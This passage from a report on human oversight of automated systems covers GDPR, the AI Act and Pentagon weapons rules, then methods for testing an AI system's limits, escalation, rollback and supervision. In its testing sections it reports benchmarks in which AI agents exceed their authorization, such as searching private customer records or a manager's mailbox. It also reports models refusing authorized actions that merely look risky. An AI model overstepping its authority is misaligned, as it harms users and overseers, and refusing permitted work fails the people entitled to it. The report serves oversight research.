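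Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues take the opposite position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people increase as users give up more control, and they are most concerned about safety, because an agent's mistakes can kill people. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents can be useful and favor partly autonomous ones that remain under human control.

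Part of this disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints people have set. A spam filter that nobody checks is fully autonomous in the sense used here, but not in theirs. Their argument therefore doesn't count against a program that sorts security alerts unsupervised, or perhaps even against a flaw-finding system confined to a test environment.

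The argument also needs more than a general link between autonomy and risk. Approving every action can tire people so much that they catch fewer errors, and the delay can help an attacker. Removing human approval may make the system safer when an action is small, reversible and has a good independent check.

The case for human oversight is much stronger for general-purpose agents with broad access, where nobody can list the possible consequences in advance. Agents that do AI research belong in this group. A flawed successor model could affect everything built with it, and there may be no reliable way to verify that its goals are the intended ones. Ghanem would let machines do much more alone than Mitchell and colleagues would, but would also have people decide whether to retrain or replace a model.

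## How laws and official guidance draw the lines

Governments restrict what some systems may do without people, but they draw the line in different places. Under European privacy law, it depends on whether a person took a real part in a decision. Under the EU's AI Act, it depends mainly on what a system is for, and under the Pentagon's rules on weapons, mostly on who chooses the target. None of the three uses the term "supervised automation", and a system in that category can fall on either side of each line.

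### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organization may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

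Most of what the online shop's response system does is probably outside Article 22. A 30-minute block is unlikely to affect anyone significantly enough, and isolating a server isn't a decision about a person. But the article could well apply if the shop were a marketplace and the system closed the account of a trader who made a living there.

Article 22 might apply even with an analyst on duty, because many of the system's decisions take effect before anyone has looked at them. Its line therefore seems to fall close to the one between approving each action and supervising a running system, so much supervised automation would count as "solely automated" when the stakes for a person are high.

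### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

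The CJEU identified three conditions, all of which must hold for Article 22 to apply:

1. There is a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. It has legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

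It concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is an automated decision. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so, and the bank might have that duty but would generally lack the information.

As a result, Article 22 prohibits this kind of scoring unless one of the exceptions applies, even if nobody complains. The German court seriously doubted whether German law provided a valid exception, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

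Supervised automation, as defined here, excludes systems that only recommend. SCHUFA's system in effect only recommended, yet the court held that it made decisions. The two positions are compatible because the definition is about which controls suit a system, while the court was asking whether an applicant could be refused without any person having really considered the refusal.

The test sets no numerical threshold, and "almost all cases" is ambiguous. If a bank's staff refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, they may never look beyond the score, or they may study each file and agree with a score that is usually right. The refusal rate is the same either way. Similarly, a high approval rate for an AI agent's requests doesn't show whether anyone read them.

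### When human involvement counts

In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes processing as automated when it is "carried out without human intervention". Taken literally, this description would let a company avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm".

The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines, revised in 2018. They said human oversight has to be meaningful and not just a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar approach in a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

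The UK has since written the test into its own version of the law. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK, though Article 22 remains in force in the EU. Under the UK articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify. The articles also allow most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, provided the organization offers safeguards such as a way to contest the decision.

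### The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, offers practical advice and explicitly does not interpret the law. It defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A footnote defines an operator as someone with the training to supervise the system and enough authority to override it.

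The paper lists mistaken assumptions that organizations make, including that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed its ratings. The EDPS recommends that organizations presume a process is automated and add effective oversight when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

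The people involved may also have no power to change anything. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied, so it lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

The paper also supports two of the four proposed properties. The first is bounded scope, which requires safeguards that stop the system from working outside its intended function, because operators' awareness of its limits isn't enough. The second is an explicit mechanism for handing over difficult cases. For example, a program that assesses welfare claims should alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared.

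The definition of "meaningful" oversight is less convincing. The EDPS defines it as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. If a system makes no mistakes for a month, even the most attentive operator can't improve its decisions, so by this definition the oversight wasn't meaningful. A better test would be whether the operator would have caught a mistake.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

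The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or serve as safety components in regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to:

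- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organizations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

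Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the European rule closest to supervised automation. It generally lets a system act without approval as long as someone can monitor and stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

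The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so a company usually can't avoid Article 14 by adding a human. The human's role can still matter, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. Adding a human can sometimes take a system outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives companies a reason to hire someone to approve whatever the system recommends.

Article 14 covers reversibility only in part. An overseer must be able to reverse the system's output, but the output's effects may not be reversible. A manager can withdraw an automatic rejection of a job applicant, but this is little help if someone else already has the job. The article also doesn't require the system to escalate anything.

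The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that breach the duties once they apply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

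### Three categories of weapon

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its categories depend on both who selects the target and whether anyone can stop the weapon afterward, so they don't form a single scale from less to more autonomy.

| Category | Who selects the target | What happens after activation | Is senior review necessary? |
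|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks individual targets or a specific group | The weapon may track the target, time its shot and home in | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | An operator can intervene and end the attack | Yes, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | The weapon needs no further input from an operator | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |

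The middle category closely matches supervised automation. The Department of Defense requires that operators be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Anyone overseeing an automated system likewise has to intervene before it does too much harm.

"Semi-autonomous" is a separate category that includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch. A person approves the target, but there may be no way to stop the missile in flight. In this report's terms, the person is in the loop for the launch and out of the loop afterward.

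Under senior review, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A similar group must approve it again before the military puts it into use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

A weapon that an operator supervises is exempt from review if it also defends bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or remotely piloted and autonomous craft, and selects only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles. A supervised weapon that selects people to attack needs approval, however closely the operator watches it.

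The directive requires bounded scope and escalation, and specifies a fallback. A weapon must complete an attack within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets require a new review, much as the shop's template lapses when its firewall software changes. The directive doesn't require reversibility, since nobody can undo a strike.

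The directive doesn't cover autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it doesn't apply to a program that attacks enemy computers without human approval, even though AI agents can already carry out such attacks.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets, so the text supports Horowitz (2025), who writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop. Officials often say that it does. After the White House ordered a revision of the directive, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop".

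"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. The vagueness is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from missile defense to small drones, but it also makes it hard to show that a particular weapon falls short.

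The boundary between the first two categories can also be unclear. An operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" for a semi-autonomous weapon, but not a whole class of targets, such as one model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it isn't clear whether a person selected those targets.

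The same weapon can also change category depending on how people use it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If so, the military could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an operator-supervised one just by changing its own procedures.

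These definitions may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

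Some lawmakers want to put a more detailed standard into law. A draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished in June would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safes that enable manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they select targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

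International rules are at an earlier stage. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The experts will have to face the same problem of definition. According to Just Security, disagreement over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon is a major reason progress has been slow so far.

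### Guidance on AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addressed AI agents directly in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The GDPR and Directive 3000.09 both predate the widespread use of agents, and the AI Act wasn't written mainly with them in mind. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before use, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. Approval is most clearly needed for high-stakes and irreversible actions.

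This guidance is closer to the four properties than any of the laws are. It starts with an action envelope and treats irreversibility as a reason to involve a person. However, it is voluntary and imposes no penalties on organizations that ignore it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that organizations document what a system is for, define and assess their processes for human oversight, and have a way to override or deactivate a system that doesn't behave as intended. In early 2026, NIST also began an initiative on standards for AI agents, part of which covers how to identify an agent and control what it is authorized to do. That work could eventually make bounded scope easier to enforce.

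### Requiring a person without a standard for their work

The most serious criticism of these rules is that they require a human to be present without specifying how well that human must perform. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, having an overseer can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the overseer. The EDPS paper cites Madeleine Elish's term for someone blamed this way, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

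Regulators have responded mainly by adding requirements about the overseer and the working conditions. The European guidelines require the overseer to have authority and competence, and Article 26 of the AI Act adds training. The EDPS recommends enough time for review, audits and sampling. The Senate committee's bill lists equipment that weapons must have. These are all inputs to oversight, and none sets a minimum share of errors the overseer must catch.

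Suppose two banks each employ a trained reviewer with full authority to overturn automatic loan refusals. One reviewer gets ten minutes for each case and catches 60% of the wrong refusals. The other gets 40 seconds and catches 5%. A regulator who learned about the time limit could object that 40 seconds is too short to consider all the relevant data. But if the second reviewer also took ten minutes and still caught only 5%, perhaps because the screen showed the automatic decision first, the bank might meet all the formal requirements.

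A single legal minimum wouldn't solve this. Catching half of all errors may be enough for a spam filter but far too little for a weapon, and people often disagree about what counts as an error in hiring. Companies could also meet the minimum by choosing easy tests. Green would instead require a government agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight will work before it uses an algorithm. The required performance could then depend on the system, and the agency would have to justify it.

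Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to verify, before the military puts a reviewed weapon into use, that its controls, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. The officials must therefore see evidence about people as well as machines. But because nobody has defined "appropriate", they have to decide how much evidence is enough.

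### The instruments compared

None of these instruments requires approved action templates, although an organization could use templates to meet several of the other requirements. In the table, "partly" means that an instrument covers only part of a property or does not specify its enforcement.

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Bounded scope | Action templates | Escalation | Reversibility | Human role |
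|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22; in force in the EU | No | No | Partly: the affected person can ask for human intervention | Partly: the person can contest the decision | Meaningful involvement takes a decision outside the article |
| EDPS paper; advice only | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: operators can stop an output before it takes effect | A trained operator monitors and can override |
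| AI Act, Article 14; applies from December 2027 and August 2028 | Partly: through the intended purpose and instructions for use | No | No | Partly: overseers can reverse the output | People can monitor, override and stop the system |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text; revision due by September 2026 | Yes: limits of time and area | No | Yes: end the attack or ask an operator | No | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
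| Singapore's agent framework; voluntary | Yes | No | Partly: approval at set checkpoints | Partly: irreversible actions are a reason for approval | People approve at checkpoints and remain accountable |
| NIST's risk framework; voluntary | Partly: organizations document the intended use | No | No | Partly: people can deactivate the system, which may not undo its effects | Organizations define and assess oversight |

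## How to test whether a system qualifies

Most rules on human oversight don't require evidence that it works in practice, but a company can gather that evidence itself. It should test the limits, templates, escalations, undo steps and supervision separately, because a good result on one, such as perfect escalation, can't make up for a bad result on another, such as nobody being able to stop the system.

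These tests have no generally accepted pass marks. The marks suggested below are starting points, and they need to be stricter for actions that could do more harm.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the online shop's response system has placed 300 blocks in a row without a mistake. If its error rate were 1%, it would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of doing this. The 300 clean trials therefore rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of about 1% remains possible, which would mean about ten mistakes a day at 1,000 actions a day.

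In general, n trials without a failure leave open any failure rate up to

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures a day at 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

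Some rules give a system more autonomy after a clean record. *Safe-SDL*, for example, suggests "hundreds of successful operations" for laboratories. Three hundred may be plenty for an action whose failure wastes five dollars of chemicals, but it is far too few for one that could start a fire. A better rule would set the highest acceptable failure rate and calculate the number of trials from it.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble future work, and that someone notices every failure. Three hundred blocks during one attack are not independent, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. If people notice only 30% of failures, the limit after 300 trials with no observed failures rises from 1% to 3.3%, or 33 failures a day.

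Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each type of action, since hundreds of clean service restarts aren't evidence that a system can safely replace passwords and access keys. Jarmak also cites a practitioner's proposal to widen autonomy once people approve about 95% of a system's requests unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports this figure. Instead, a team should decide how large an increase in failures would be unacceptable and calculate how many observations it would need to detect that increase. For rare and serious failures, that number may exceed all the actions the system will ever take, in which case even a record with no failures can't justify more autonomy.

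Fixed rules need a different kind of test. A firewall that rejects one 31-minute block because the limit is 30 will normally reject the next one too, so trying many different limits is more useful than repeating one test 300 times. Huynh and colleagues tested 30 borderline alerts without a failure. If those alerts are treated as a random sample, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. If they are treated as a check of fixed rules, they are good evidence that the program follows its written thresholds, but Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show the thresholds are the best ones.

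### Bounded scope: try to exceed every limit

To test bounded scope, someone goes through the action envelope and attempts actions just inside, at and beyond each limit. For the shop's blocks, the attempts should include:

- a 20th and a 21st block within an hour
- a block lasting 31 minutes
- a block on a range of addresses
- a block on the payment provider's address
- several blocks requested at the same instant, in case the counter misses some
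- a command sent straight to the firewall with the response system's credentials

A system passes if no prohibited action takes effect and every permitted action works. Without the second condition, a system that refused everything would pass.

If the system uses a language model, the tester should send these requests directly instead of asking the model to make them. The model might refuse to block the payment provider, and the test then wouldn't show whether anything else would have stopped the block.

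In an isolated copy of the system, the tester should also switch off each component that the limits depend on. Jarmak calls a check "fail-open" if it stops enforcing its limit when something it needs breaks. One of Jarmak's systems had a check that was supposed to prevent code changes until someone had reproduced the bug, but it stopped preventing them when a required program was missing.

Testers can count a prohibited action only if they observe it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires testers to set up logging before a test begins, covering every channel through which an agent could take an out-of-scope action. For the shop, the logs include the firewall's own records as well as the response system's log.

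### How often AI agents exceed their authority

Several 2026 benchmarks measure how often agents try to exceed their authority when nothing stops them. These rates suggest how often a deployed system's enforcement will have to block such attempts, but they don't show whether the system has bounded scope.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authorization. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions the user hasn't authorized. For example, an agent may read a programming forum to diagnose an error but may not post there from the user's account. The test environment deliberately leaves the unauthorized action possible but always provides a permitted way to finish the task.

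Across 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software around it. Giving models more time to reason made almost no overall difference. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%), so a company that tests only against attackers will miss many of these violations.

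If an agent oversteps in 19.2% of its tasks and carries out 50 tasks a day, it will overstep in about ten of them. Enforcement that stops 99% of these oversteps would still let one through roughly every ten days.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found higher rates of overstepping on 648 tasks that each included a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent only has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already has, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The most capable of the 13 models they tested overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. These rates come from a stress test and don't describe ordinary use, because an automated check accepted a task only if an agent took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs.

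The same study shows why testers should measure completed work along with violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but overstepped in 57% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, mostly because it completed just 27% of the tasks. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks at least one of eight models finished without overstepping.

Stating explicitly what a task authorizes can greatly reduce out-of-scope changes. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents made such changes in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 tasks, respectively. After the researchers added a statement of what each task authorized, none of the agents made any. Each agent's true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

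Explicit scope statements also make a test easier for the agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* argues that an agent given an explicit scope only has to match its actions to the text, whereas users rarely list everything that is off-limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which removing the scope statement raised one agent's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. A company should therefore write clear scope statements for real work, but also test the agent without one in case someone forgets to include it.

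Tasks that an agent can't finish legitimately are also a useful test. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 security tasks whose goals an agent can reach only by breaking the stated limits, so reaching the goal shows that it broke them. An agent that doesn't reach the goal may still have tried to break them, so a separate AI judge examines the run for prohibited actions. The shop could similarly plant an alert that its system can clear only by isolating a production server, then see whether the system asks the analyst or looks for a way around the limit.

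### Templates: replay past cases

A template test has two parts. The first checks each action the system has already taken against the template in force at the time. Independent records should confirm that the preconditions were true, the settings were within range, the result was as expected, and the undo step worked or remained available. Every action should pass, because even one that matches no valid template shows that the system can act outside its templates.

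The second part is to run the template on past alerts without carrying out any actions. The shop could take three months of alerts, find every block the template would have placed, and compare each one with what analysts later concluded about the address. A reasonable pass mark for a 30-minute block might be a wrong-block rate below 2%, after allowing for chance. The alerts should come from a different period than those used to write the template. Otherwise, the test would mostly confirm that the template fits the cases it was based on.

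The logs must include requests that people rejected or never answered, as well as actions that went ahead. Jarmak warns that logging only executed actions makes a system look better than it is, because the rejected requests are missing.

Replay can't fully reproduce what would have happened. If the template had blocked an address at 2:00, the logins recorded from that address at 2:05 wouldn't have occurred, and the attacker might have switched to another address. The shop should therefore follow a successful replay with a short live trial in which an analyst approves each block.

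### Escalation: plant cases that need a person

To test escalation, the shop can plant cases that it already knows should or shouldn't go to the analyst. A miss is a case the system should have escalated but didn't, and a false alarm is one it escalated unnecessarily.

The planted cases shouldn't be easy to sort by appearance. Pochampally mentions AgentBoundary, a benchmark that varies how risky an action looks and whether the agent has permission for it. Models generally blocked unauthorized actions but often refused authorized ones that looked risky. The shop should therefore plant alarming cases that the system may handle alone, such as restarting a stalled payment service, and routine-looking ones that need a person, such as a password-guessing alert that traces back to the payment provider.

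The system should handle the planted cases as live work, since models request help less often when acting than their answers about hypothetical actions suggest. For triggers that a simple program can detect, such as the 21st block in an hour, the system should pass only if it misses none. It will miss some triggers that require judgment. If it misses none of 60 planted cases, its miss rate is probably below 5%.

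The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how much time reviewers have. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 need a person's review. If it misses 10% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest, reviewers receive 18 necessary requests and 49 unnecessary ones. At six minutes per request, they spend 6.7 hours a day on reviews, almost three-quarters of it on false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the total to 2.8 hours.

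Some test requests should go unanswered, including at night, to check that the system uses its fallback and doesn't act without permission.

Asking for help may be a sign that a system stays within its authority. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, since agents may have asked more often on tasks where they were less likely to overstep.

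### Reversibility: run timed rollback drills

In a rollback drill, testers perform an action on a realistic copy of the system, wait as long as an error would typically go unnoticed, and then try to restore an acceptable state. Someone who didn't design the undo procedure should carry it out from the written instructions, without help from the AI system. The testers record how long recovery takes, what it costs and how often it succeeds.

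The clock should stop only when the service works properly again. For the shop, this means customers can log in and pay, not just that the undo command has finished.

A higher claimed success rate requires more drills. With no failures, 59 drills are enough to show a success rate above 95%, 149 to show one above 98%, and 299 to show one above 99%. The shop can easily automate 299 tests of lifting a block. Reconnecting an isolated server takes 20 minutes, so even 59 drills would take about 20 hours. Fourteen successful drills take less than five hours but show only a success rate above 80%.

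The drills should also include interruptions. Huynh and colleagues stopped their response system mid-action and then restarted it. In one case, it found the expected firewall rule already in place and marked the work complete without repeating it. In the other, it couldn't confirm what had happened, so it stopped and waited for a person. Two tests give almost no information about how often this recovery would fail in practice, but they check that the system handles both situations as intended. The shop should also crash its response system just after it places a block, to check that the firewall still removes the block after 30 minutes.

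### Supervision: planted faults and halt drills

A halt drill tests whether an overseer can stop the system in time. During an ordinary shift, a tester plants a fault without warning the overseer, such as a template that starts blocking harmless test addresses. The tester records when the fault begins, when the overseer notices it, when the overseer presses stop and when the last action ends. The last action must end before the harm would become permanent.

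*Safe-SDL* recommends measuring "intervention latency", the time from detecting a hazard to starting a protective action. This leaves out the time it takes to notice the hazard and the time it takes for the action to work. Both also matter, and either could be the longest part.

Testers can also plant faults to measure how many errors the analyst catches. Some faults should set off no alarm, because people easily catch those that do. If the analyst catches 24 of 30, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could be from about 63% to 90%.

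Gaube and colleagues describe three standards for oversight, and each needs its own test. To test whether a person can take over, a tester can switch the system off and time the handover. To test whether a person detects errors, the tester needs to plant faults that trigger no alert. To show that people and the system do better together than either does alone, the company has to compare people alone, the system alone, and the two together on the same cases.

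Ghanem lists seven conditions for competent human review, with an indicator for each. The last column gives examples of poor results for the shop.

| Condition | Indicator | A poor result in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted faults the reviewer catches without the machine's help | The analyst can't recognize password guessing in the raw logs |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue | A review takes six minutes, but a decision is due in two |
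| Information | Missing items in decision records | Requests don't show how many customers share an address |
| Judgment before verdict | Share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the machine's, and how often the two disagreed | The analyst always sees "isolate server" before the evidence |
| Vigilance | Share of planted faults caught over time, and overrides compared with the machine's error rate | The catch rate falls from 80% in January to 30% in June |
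| Organizational independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | The reviewer reports to the manager who built the system |
| Power to halt | Time to halt in logged drills | Nobody has used the stop control since its installation |

The indicators are more useful together. An analyst who catches 80% of planted faults without the machine but only 30% during normal supervision has the necessary skill. More training probably wouldn't help, but a shorter shift or a better display might.

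Ghanem also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing its work. This is right in the long run, but a short run of approvals is weak evidence. If 2% of the machine's requests are wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of those, the reviewer will reject about one request in 100. That reviewer still has a 37% chance of approving 100 requests in a row, and about a 5% chance of approving 300.

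### Testing whether a checker shares the system's mistakes

Ghanem's measure of whether a checker is independent of the system is called the coincident-failure ratio. It compares the errors that slip past the checker with the number we would expect if the two failed independently:

ρ = e / (b × m)

Here b is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, m is the share of independently planted errors that the checker misses, and e is the share of all outputs that are wrong and that the checker misses.

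Suppose the system errs in 10% of cases, the checker misses 20% of planted errors, and 5% of all cases are errors that slip through. The checker then misses half of the system's own errors, compared with a fifth of the planted ones. If the system and the checker failed independently, 2% of cases (0.10 × 0.20) would be undetected errors. The ratio of the actual rate to this expected rate is 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5. At 1,000 cases a day, 50 errors go undetected instead of 20.

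A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the system and the checker have similar training, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with the system wrong in 2% of them and the checker missing 10% of errors. In the other half, the system is wrong in 18% and the checker misses 30%. Their average rates are still 10% and 20%, and they fail independently within each group. But errors slip through in 2.8% of all cases, so the ratio is 1.4. In general, e equals b × m plus the covariance between the system's error rate and the checker's miss rate across cases.

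To measure the ratio, Ghanem recommends using a set of cases with known errors, some made by the system and some planted independently, along with error-free cases for comparison. Results should be reported separately for each type of error, since a checker might be independent on one type and not on another. Testers should keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, because an attacker who knows them could learn to get past the checker.

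Small tests give very imprecise ratios. If the ratio of 2.5 comes from 100 of the system's own errors and 100 planted ones, the true value is probably between about 1.6 and 3.9. With 20 of each, the range is about 0.9 to 6.7, which includes 1, so the checker might be fully independent.

Ghanem lets the accountable owner decide what ratio is acceptable. The pass mark should also limit e, the share of errors that go undetected, because a checker that misses 90% of every kind of error still has a good ratio, 1. The ratio is more useful for deciding whether to replace a checker with a different kind.

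The same method works for human reviewers. To test whether seeing the machine's verdict first raises its analyst's ratio, the shop could hide the verdict in a random half of its server-isolation requests until the analyst has recorded an opinion.

### The online shop's results

Here is how the shop's system might perform, with invented results.

| Test | Result | Pass mark | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
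| Bounded scope | 2 of 240 prohibited actions took effect | None | No |
| Templates | 3 of 412 blocks in the replay were wrong | Below 2%, allowing for chance | Yes |
| Escalation | 1 of 60 necessary requests missed; 3 of 60 other cases escalated | Misses below 10%, allowing for chance; false alarms at most 5% | Yes |
| Undoing a block | 300 of 300 within 1 minute | Above 99%, allowing for chance | Yes |
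| Reconnecting a server | 12 of 14 within 20 minutes | 14 of 14 | No |
| Halt drills, daytime | 19 of 20 within 15 minutes | At least 19 of 20 | Yes |
| Halt drills, evening | 11 of 20 within 15 minutes | At least 19 of 20 | No |

These failures have different consequences. Both prohibited actions were blocks that the system placed beyond the hourly limit, just after its counter had restarted from zero. Until the company fixes this, the limit isn't fully enforced, so the system doesn't qualify as supervised automation. The company could make the system refuse new blocks after a restart until the counter recovers the correct total. It should then repeat all the scope tests, because the repair might have introduced a new fault.

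The evening analyst also answers customer calls, which explains the slow halts. The company could hire someone else for the calls or require approval for each block after 6 p.m. If it does neither, the system will be supervised during the day but not in the evening.

The failed server drills don't affect whether the system qualifies, because an analyst already has to approve every isolation. They do mean the company shouldn't remove that approval step.

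Even in the daytime, 19 successes in 20 drills let us be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 78%. That may be enough for 30-minute blocks, but not for actions that could do lasting damage.

### Autonomy certificates

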